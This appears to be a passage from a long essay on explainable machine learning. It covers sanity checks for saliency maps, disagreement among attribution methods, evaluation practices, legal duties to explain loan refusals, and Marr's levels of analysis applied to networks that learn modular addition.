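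### Heat maps and the sanity checks of 2018

Researchers should check that a local method's output depends on the model at all before asking which question the method answers. For image classifiers, they usually display the pixel scores as a heat map, or saliency map. They had often judged these maps by eye before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests.

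In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on that learning. In the second test, they shuffled the labels on images of digits and clothing and trained networks on the mislabelled images. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Adebayo and colleagues then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

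Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that matter to a network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, but the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings, with signs included, fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible whatever the gradients are. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced images strikingly similar to some of the maps.

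*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that whether Guided Backpropagation passes the sanity checks depends on the images. In composite images where only one object determined the label, it highlighted that object and passed. Researchers still run the checks on new methods, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did for an image classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes them in its ten-item checklist for attribution studies, though its summary table gives Integrated Gradients a clear pass that Adebayo and colleagues did not give it.

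A method has to pass this check, but passing doesn't settle which method to use. If the lender replaced max with min, gradient times input would give 0 and 0.9, removal 0.9 and 0.9, and Shapley values 0.45 and 0.45. All three sets of scores change with the model, so all three methods pass.

### The disagreement problem

Data scientists run into these differences in their daily work. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used local methods at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Twenty-four considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable. They looked instead at which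 features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. The simplest is the share of the top k features that explanations A and B have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k.

Stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign, or both. The team compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, with whole regions as features, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, with single pixels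 as features.

One would expect much of this from the loan example. On the COMPAS data, gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, and plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. A slope and a slope multiplied by an input are different quantities, so they can rank features differently, just as price per kilo and total price can rank groceries differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states the general principle that disagreement between methods is informative about the model only if the methods share a baseline, a path and a way of removing features.

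That is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help people who treat the scores as competing answers to one question. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 participants from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7%. They usually based their choice on a method's theory or publication date, on whether an explanation matched their intuition, or on the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two suggested measures such as fidelity to the model.

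The classification is partly to blame, but I suspect the methods' shared output format did more harm. Krishna and colleagues chose only local, post-hoc methods that produce feature scores, so the category determined which methods they compared. The data scientists, though, were already running several methods side by side. Each method produces a list of inputs with positive and negative scores, and people would be inclined to compare these lists even if nobody had ever used the word "local".

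*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responded by training models so that explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable setting for the amount of agreement. But agreement is easiest to get from a simple model. If a model only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, gradient times input, removal and Shapley values all give identical scores when the baseline is zero. Training for agreement may therefore change the model more than it improves the explanations.

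### What the scores reveal about nearby inputs

Even if attribution methods agreed perfectly, their scores could still fail to show how a model behaves near a given input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, scores from methods that are both complete and linear can be no better than random guessing for working out this behavior. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

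To see why, suppose that a model predicts risk from loan length alone. The predicted risk is 0 at the baseline, rises to 0.9 for medium loans and falls back to 0.6 at the applicant's loan length. Completeness requires the score for loan length to be 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The score is positive, yet a slightly longer loan would *lower* the risk. A model whose predicted risk rose steadily from 0 to 0.6 would give the same score. The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it elsewhere to produce any desired score.

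Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that risk rises with an input or that it falls. Let specificity be the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

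Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

Since this is a worst case, trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores predicted what happened when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. For small enough changes, a plain gradient provably reveals whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

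Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of clinical trials that drew the inference the theorem undermines. The study took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on many changed inputs. For our applicant, three runs would be enough. With no length risk, the loan still scores 0.9. With no debt, it still scores 1. With both signs cut to 0.4, it scores 0.4 and is approved.

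In the models that this theorem's proof constructs, all complete and linear methods agree on the score, yet the score gives no information about nearby inputs. The theorem therefore does not show that disagreement among methods is unavoidable, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites it for that claim.

The same survey is more reliable on evaluation, where it distinguishes faithfulness to the model, stability and plausibility to people. It lists usefulness separately, to be measured with real users doing a real task. The loan model shows how faithfulness and stability can conflict. Applicants at (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) are almost identical, but gradient times input jumps from (1, 0) for the first to (0, 1) for the second, while the Shapley values barely move, from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505). Gradient times input is accurate about small changes but unstable. Shapley values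 are stable, but they give debt nearly half the credit for the first applicant's score, even though slightly lowering the debt would not change that score.

### Legal duties to explain single decisions

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused borrowers a local explanation, namely the principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, suggests a baseline for finding these reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

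This advice suits a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. On a scorecard, removing a factor and calculating its Shapley value give the same result if both use the same baseline. But max(x₁, x₂) doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender has to choose a method, and the choice can change the reasons the applicant reads.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for such organisations, the right applies even if a human took part in the decision, whereas Article 22 of the EU's data protection law covers only fully automated decisions. The main elements of one decision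 require a local explanation. The system's role in the procedure is broader and could include how loan officers are supposed to use the system's score.

It is unclear whether a refused borrower can already use this right in December 2026. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable. The amended text, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps the August date for the Act in general but defers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date seems unchanged. However, the deferred sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring among the uses postponed to 2 December 2027. The right may therefore be in force but have little effect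 on lending until then. The deferred sections also require the system's provider to supply the information a lender would need to explain its decision.

Both laws favour local explanations, but they are unlikely to be why researchers produced so many local methods. By 2013 researchers were already making gradient maps for photographs, where nobody had a legal right to an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues mention regulation as only one possible use of such methods, alongside debugging and finding bias. A simpler explanation is that these methods take little computation, since a gradient for one output requires a single backward pass through the network. The law probably did more to sustain demand for local methods in lending.

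### Groups of people and long runs of actions

Some questions are about more than one output but less than the whole model. Some taxonomies have a middle category for these, which Speith calls "cohort", and the loan model is a good argument for having one. Among applicants whose loan length is the worse sign, the score is the loan length, and among the others it is the debt. Together these statements describe the model exactly, while the global average of one third each is wrong for both groups. Averages can also hide small groups. If a model used postcodes only for the 5% of applicants who had recently moved to the country, postcodes would contribute little to a global summary, and a regulator looking for discrimination could miss their use.

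The distinction between local and global explanations is harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps. Suppose an agent handles a loan application in thirty steps, which include looking up the credit record, writing notes, requesting a payslip and refusing the loan. It isn't obvious which of these outputs a local explanation should cover. An explanation of the refusal alone might mostly point to the agent's own notes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats attribution as largely an open problem even for a single response from a large language model, because the same prompt can produce different responses and the useful unit could be anything from a word fragment to a document.

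Agents are harder to explain because their later steps depend on earlier ones. To measure the effect of step 5, an investigator could delete it and keep the other steps as they were, or delete it and let the agent continue from there. As in the loan example, these are different questions, and their answers could differ greatly. Shapley values for thirty steps would involve more than a billion combinations, many of which would require running the agent again. The investigator probably needs an account of how one step led to another, which is neither a score for one output nor a summary of everything the agent does.

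### Choosing an explanation for an applicant or a regulator

The best defence of the split between local and global explanations is that it helps people choose a method. A refused applicant wants to know about their own case, while a regulator needs to see patterns across a hundred thousand refusals. Asking whether an explanation should cover one case or all of them rules out many unsuitable methods straight away, and a newcomer can understand the question without mathematics.

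Speith's view only partly supports this defence. He thinks dimensions such as local and global are best for getting an overview of the field, but he recommends sorting by result for people choosing a method for an application. Neither approach would have been enough in the loan example, because gradient times input, removal and Shapley values are all local and all produce feature scores. The applicant also needs to know what the lender compared them with and which changes it considered. A lender could include both in a refusal letter: "Compared with applicants we only just approved, you asked for a longer loan and have more debt. Improving only one of these would not have changed our decision."

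## Three kinds of evaluation and how often each is used

A lender could test a refusal letter like this one by sending it to refused applicants and seeing how many succeed the next time. It could also ask volunteers what they understood, or have software check the letter against the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, classified evaluations along these lines:

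- **Application-grounded evaluation** tests an explanation with its intended users on their real task. Doctors might use it to diagnose patients, while the evaluators check whether they make fewer errors.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** simplifies the task so that almost anyone can take part. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out what would change that output.
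- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. A formal measure, such as the number of rules in a list, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that formal measures are most appropriate once studies with people have supported them. For example, a new algorithm's ability to find shorter rule lists is evidence of better explanations only if someone has already shown that people understand shorter lists better. They made exceptions for cases where experiments would be unethical and for methods that are "not yet mature".

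They also asked researchers to match the test to the claim. Someone who claims to help doctors should run a study with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task. Someone who claims only to have a better algorithm for finding short rule lists can rely on a formal measure.

### One refusal letter in three tests

The same lender uses the higher of two warning signs as the risk score and approves scores up to 0.5. Suppose the first sign is the length of the loan, with 60 months counting as 1, and the second is existing debt, with $20,000 counting as 1. The refused applicant, whose warning signs were 1 and 0.9, wanted a 60-month loan and owes $18,000. This time the letter gives a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have led to a different decision: "We would have approved a loan of 30 months if your debt had been $10,000."

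For a formal test, software checks whether the model would approve the changed application and whether a smaller change would have been enough. The new score is max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, so the model approves. The total change is

|1 − 0.5| + |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.9,

and nothing smaller would work, because an approved application needs both signs at 0.5 or below. The letter gets full marks.

For a simplified test, the lender recruits people online, shows them the letter and asks what the model would do with another applicant, who wants 24 months and owes $16,000. The signs are 0.4 and 0.8, so the model refuses. But the letter doesn't mention that a short loan can't make up for a large debt. Many readers would probably guess that it can and predict an approval, in which case the letter would fail. If the lender instead asked what the original applicant should have changed, readers could copy the answer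 from the letter, and the letter would pass.

To test the letter on the real task, the lender could follow refused applicants for a year and compare those who got the letter with those who got only a refusal. An applicant may understand the letter fully but be unable to act on it. Repaying the same sum in half the time would nearly double the monthly payments, and paying off $8,000 of debt could take years.

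People seem to judge suggested changes by whether they are feasible. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 41 participants considered changes to income and credit score. One would not pick a credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another could not realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. The total of 0.9 in the formal test does not reflect such limits.

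A letter can also score worse on the formal test but work better in practice. Suppose it recommended 24 months and a debt of $8,000. The total change would be 1.1, so the letter would rank lower on the formal measure, but an applicant who followed it would still get the loan if their debt rose slightly before they reapplied.

Simplified tests are much easier to arrange than real ones. To test *GAM Coach* (2023), an interactive tool that helps people find changes that would get them a loan, its developers recruited 41 US crowdworkers. They chose lending partly because the task requires no expert knowledge. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are Model Explanations Useful in Practice?*, reported that in tests closer to real use, explanations did not help detect fraud or match papers to peer reviewers. They noted that researchers typically optimise explanation methods for narrow technical objectives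 that have little to do with the claimed uses.

### Counts of tests with people

Three papers differ widely on how often researchers test explanations with people: *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), and *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026).

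| Review | Papers | Share tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduced a method, from 12 computer science conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers and preprints with explainability terms in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
| *Position* | just over 600 papers from three machine learning conferences, 2023–2025 | 11% |

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of conference papers for words such as "explain" and "interpret" and read the papers they found. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing, and 58% included a quantitative evaluation. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts in a real application, which is the kind of test Doshi-Velez and Kim considered strongest. Those studies appeared in about 5% of all the papers.

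The figure of 0.7% is probably much too low. Suh and colleagues searched the Scopus database for explainable AI papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They found 253, read them, and counted 128 that had tested explanations with people. But their search terms left out "user study", a standard name for such a test. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times the 128 that Suh and colleagues counted. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be at least 3.3%.

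The total of 18,254 is also too high, since the search would catch essays on transparent AI along with papers that propose a method. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at only 7%. Their more reliable finding is that, of the 237 relevant papers that mentioned something like human testing or feedback, 46% had not tested their explanations with people. Some had used human data only to train the model.

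*Position*, the newest count, used a language model to read the papers and record what each one claimed to have done. In 56% of them, the researchers claimed to have tested whether explanations were faithful to the model. The share with user studies was close to 11% at all three conferences, but about 19% at the main computer vision conference and 20% at a leading language processing conference in 2025. Nauta and colleagues included both of these conferences and counted only papers that introduced a method, so comparing the two reviews doesn't show that user studies became rarer.

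A user study may also be weak evidence. According to Pičulin and colleagues, most of the studies they examined could not be reproduced, did not discuss their limitations, and had no baseline or placebo explanation for comparison. A placebo explanation looks like a reason but contains no useful information, so researchers can use it to test whether people simply like getting reasons. Suh and colleagues found studies that measured little more than whether participants considered something explainable, and others that used college students in place of pilots or doctors.

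### Whether the scheme encouraged formal tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim may have made it easier to avoid testing with people by giving formal tests a respectable name, "functionally-grounded evaluation". *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), a thesis on assessing explanations of single predictions, explicitly based its framework on this kind of evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's exception for methods that are "not yet mature" is also very broad, because almost any method is immature when its inventors first publish it. A researcher could therefore cite their scheme and skip testing with people without breaking its rules.

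But the habit predates the scheme. When Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it, they described researchers who declared a type of model interpretable and then optimised within that type. Nauta and colleagues cite an earlier review of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017, only 21% of which contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. In January 2018, less than a year after the scheme appeared, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) still found few studies of explainable AI with human participants.

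The later trend also counts against the idea that the scheme drove out user studies. In Nauta and colleagues' data for 2016 to 2020, the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%, while the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotes fell. Formal tests seem to have replaced hand-picked examples, which is an improvement. User studies might have become more common without the scheme, but nothing in these figures suggests it.

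Cost and speed are simpler reasons for using formal tests. Experiments with people take time and money, and often need ethics approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that such experiments might be beyond a machine learning researcher's resources. Formal tests are also much faster. Researchers can produce thousands of different explanations by changing a few settings, far more than they could show to participants.

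Reviewing norms probably matter too. *Position* found that 77% of the machine learning papers it sampled presented a new method as their main contribution, and it calls on reviewers to recognise evaluation design as a contribution in its own right. If they don't, a researcher who spends half a year on a careful user study may get less credit than one who invents another method. The higher shares at the vision and language conferences fit this explanation, since researchers there had access to the same scheme. However, those two samples contained only 79 and 108 papers, and work on vision and language may be easier to test with people.

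The scheme seems to have named an existing habit more than it caused it, though the name has lasted. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that current classifications of evaluation still show the scheme's influence and that automatic tests dominate. One could test whether the scheme gave researchers an excuse to skip human studies by counting how many of the papers that cite it in support of a formal measure also cite a human study of that measure.

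### Formal tests of understanding and of faithfulness

Functionally-grounded evaluation includes measures with quite different purposes. The length of a rule list is a proxy for how well people will understand it, so it needs support from human studies. A faithfulness test instead compares the explanation with the model, which people can't do well by looking. If a letter says an application was refused because of the applicant's postcode, readers may find the explanation unreasonable even if it accurately describes an unreasonable model.

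Nauta and colleagues cite warnings that user studies may favour simple explanations that match what people expect over those that better reflect the model, and that heat maps could look convincing even when they failed Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks.

Whether an explanation is faithful and whether anybody can use it are separate questions, so researchers who test only the first aren't necessarily avoiding a user study. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, recommend treating the algorithm that produces an explanation and the interface that presents it as separate components, which would make it clearer which part a given test supports.

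Some formal tests measure neither faithfulness nor understanding. In Nauta and colleagues' review, 73 papers quantitatively evaluated only one of twelve desirable properties, often coherence, which means agreement with what people already believe. An accurate explanation that mentioned postcodes would score badly on a coherence test if people didn't expect postcodes to matter.

### Explanations for applicants, researchers and auditors

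In *XAI is in trouble*, Weber, Johs and colleagues (2024) list four problems in explainable AI: limited and inconsistent evaluation, disagreement about the field's scope, a lack of precise and shared definitions, and flawed motivations for the research. They attribute these to the pitfalls of interdisciplinary work or to insufficient scientific rigour. If they are right, cheaper user studies won't be enough to fix evaluation, because a machine learning researcher may claim that an explanation is easy to understand without noticing that this is a claim about psychology.

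One reply is that many explanations aren't meant for the public. The survey in *Position* included 34 people who had used or studied post-hoc methods. Of these, 62% named machine learning researchers and practitioners as an intended audience, 50% named experts in other fields, and 29% named non-experts. The survey was small and most respondents worked in academia, but it suggests that a typical user may be closer to an engineer than to a loan applicant.

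The reply is strongest for research on a model's internals. An auditor tracing how an applicant's name affects a mortgage decision may need to know about layers and activations, and it does not matter whether a crowdworker can follow the account. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a review of interpretability in language processing, found that people who do not develop these models were less interested in the models' internal components. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) suggests that mechanistic researchers run fewer human evaluations partly because they have traditionally wanted explanations that help experts debug models. Suh and colleagues accept that broad human testing is probably unnecessary for work on scientific discovery or on how a system works, although they think such work is a small minority.

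This is a good argument against testing every explanation on laypeople, but not against testing with people. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, an auditing tool should be tested with auditors. Researchers could give them several mortgage models, some with a deliberately planted bias, and check whether they find the bias more often with the tool than without it. Barez and colleagues propose similar tests for mechanistic explanations, in which people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs or suggest fixes for its errors. They warn that an explanation clear to a mechanistic researcher may be opaque to an expert in another field, and vice versa.

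Experts can also be too easily satisfied. Of the 34 respondents in the survey, 15% had not checked whether their explanations were correct but thought they would be, because the explanations matched their expectations. Only 12% had run a user study.

Testing with experts will become harder as AI systems produce more of the explanations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) calls manual evaluation impractical for automated interpretability research, and instead tests whether a system can reproduce the explanations that human researchers gave in six published studies of circuits. A high score means that the system agrees with those researchers, but doesn't establish that they were right or that an auditor could use what they found.

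## Marr's levels of analysis applied to neural networks

Two correct accounts of the same circuit can differ because they describe it at different levels. In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information:

- **Computational level:** what the system computes, and why that is the right thing to compute.
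- **Algorithmic level:** how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and which steps lead from one to the other.
- **Implementation level:** which physical parts carry out those steps.

One of Marr's examples was a cash register. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recounts his argument that addition is the right computation because it matches what people expect of shopping, for instance that the total doesn't depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the items. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe the lower levels. The register could work in decimal digits and carry tens, or work in binary, and could be a mechanical device or a silicon chip.

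Marr separated the levels because answering a question at one level doesn't answer the questions at the others. Someone can know that a cash register adds without knowing whether it works in binary, and its wiring diagram doesn't explain why a shop needs a total. He also thought it was a mistake to start with the parts, and argued that someone who wants to understand how birds fly should study aerodynamics before feathers.

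### Addition on a clock

Small networks that learn to add are a good test of the scheme because everyone agrees on what they should compute. Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on this task with p = 113. The network trained on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and was tested on the rest.

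At first the network memorised the training pairs. It soon got all of them right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

At the computational level, the trained network outputs the remainder of a + b. It does so because training penalised wrong answers and large weights. Grokking did not occur without the penalty on large weights.

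To find the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for patterns in the weights and activations and found that nearly everything was periodic. Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is a frequency. The network then works as follows:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle, so that a becomes (cos wa, sin wa) and b becomes (cos wb, sin wb).
2. It adds the two angles with the help of the identities

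   cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

   sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

3. It gives every possible answer c the score

   cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc,

   which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single circle barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, so an answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

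At the implementation level, the embedding matrix, which holds 128 weights for each number, places the numbers on the circles. The attention heads and a layer of 512 units multiply the sines and cosines, and the output weights calculate the scores. These weights consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. They also replaced the network's output scores with the formula in step 3, fitting only one weight for each frequency. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores and had a lower error on the test pairs than the network.

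The account also explained the jump in accuracy. The circles formed gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low, and the jump came when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Someone who watched only the outputs would have thought the network learned to add suddenly.

### A second way to add

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some similar networks trained with p = 59 add in a different way. It calls the new algorithm the Pizza and uses the name Clock for the one described above.

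The Pizza algorithm also starts with two points on a circle, but it takes their midpoint instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 2 and 4 and the midpoint of 1 and 5 both lie in the direction of 3. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the line through 3 and 9. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

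This works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The weakness is visible in the formula for the score,

|cos w(a − b)/2| × cos w(a + b − c),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that falls to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides. Networks get around this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. With only one circle, a Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right. With three it got 91.4%.

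Complete networks of both kinds reach 100% accuracy and have circles in their embeddings, so neither accuracy nor the embeddings can show which algorithm a network uses. Zhong and colleagues instead compared the gradients of the score with respect to the two points. The Pizza's score depends on the points only through their midpoint, so the same small nudge to either point has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of nudging one point depends on where the other is. On a scale where 1 means that the two gradients always point the same way, one network scored 0.99 and another 0.33. Zhong and colleagues also found that, in the network that scored 0.99, the score for the correct answer varied with a − b, as expected from the Pizza formula.

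A network's architecture largely determines which algorithm it learns. The Clock must multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the influence of attention, the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Some networks may combine the two. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task had circular embeddings, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of the others largely unexplained.

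### One algorithm or two

The number of algorithms identified has changed since then. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the analysis in *A Toy Model of Universality* to other mathematical operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a list, hoping to find one mechanism behind them all. Stander and colleagues later found a different mechanism in networks trained on rearrangements. But McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single algorithm.

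The argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A network can't split 113 into smaller factors in this way, because it is prime, but it can do something similar. A unit at frequency 14 responds to a group of answers that are neighbours on that frequency's circle, and so differ by 8, 16 and so on. Units at other frequencies respond to different groups, and the correct answer is the one that the groups share.

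McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, with up to four layers. They compared it to a standard graph search method, which stays the same whether programmers implement it with a linked list or a queue.

On this view, Zhong and colleagues' two algorithms are one algorithm with two implementations. The measurements don't conflict. The gradients of Clock and Pizza networks still differ, and the two groups of researchers disagree only about how much detail belongs in the description of an algorithm. The right amount depends on what one wants to predict. One needs to know whether a network is a Pizza to predict which sums it will be least confident about, because only Pizza networks have trouble with opposite numbers. The shared description is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will use as p grows, since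 the number grows roughly with the logarithm of p in all these networks.

A benchmark can therefore easily compare methods unfairly. Suppose one scored interpretability methods on whether they labelled pairs of trained networks "same" or "different". For a Clock and a Pizza, an accuracy test gives "same", the gradient test gives "different", and McCracken and colleagues' comparison of units gives "same". The benchmark would have to mark at least one of these answers wrong, although each is correct about what its method measures. Its designers could avoid this by stating whether "same" refers to the function, the steps or some more abstract description of the steps.

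Researchers have kept using the example. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that learned to add from pictures. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the explanation to design networks. It restricts the network's geometry, or makes the network treat both inputs alike, changes that are expected to let it skip the long period of memorisation.

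### Proposals to sort methods by level

Researchers who knew Marr's levels from cognitive science and neuroscience brought them into machine learning. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, hoped the levels would stop researchers from arguing past each other. One of their examples is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. Its goal is to maximise the game score, its algorithm is a procedure called Q-learning, and its implementation includes the neural network.

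A critic complained that DQN doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is. Hamrick and Mohamed point out that this complaint could be about the goal, which rewards points rather than knowledge of objects, or about the network, whose representations may be poorly suited to objects. Answering one version of the complaint will not satisfy a critic who meant the other.

These levels describe how a system learns. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, object that they reveal nothing about what a trained network represents. They argue that, without some interpretation, one can apply the levels to a trained network only trivially, by calling its activations the representation and its calculations the algorithm. This argument is convincing for modular addition. Before Nanda and colleagues studied their network, anyone could have said that it represented each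 number with 128 others and then multiplied matrices, but this would have been equally true while the network was still memorising.

Others have used Marr's levels to sort interpretability methods. Jumelet's thesis on grammar in language models, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), does this in its overview of the field. Surveys by He and colleagues and by Ku and colleagues do too, and they pair each level with methods from the study of the mind and brain. The same method often appears at different levels in different works.

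| Method | Jumelet | He and colleagues | Ku and colleagues | Davies and Khakzar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | computational | computational | computational or algorithmic | – |
| Feature attribution | algorithmic | – | – | "behaviourist" |
| Probes | algorithmic | algorithmic | – | algorithmic |
| Sparse autoencoders | – | algorithmic | implementation | algorithmic |
| Circuit analysis | implementation | implementation | implementation | algorithmic |

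Jumelet treats feature attribution as algorithmic because it shows which words led to a prediction. For a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", attribution may show that "keys" made the model favour "are" over "is". Davies and Khakzar compare the same methods to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied stimuli and responses and ignored what happened in between. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) leaves attribution to inputs out of its scheme.

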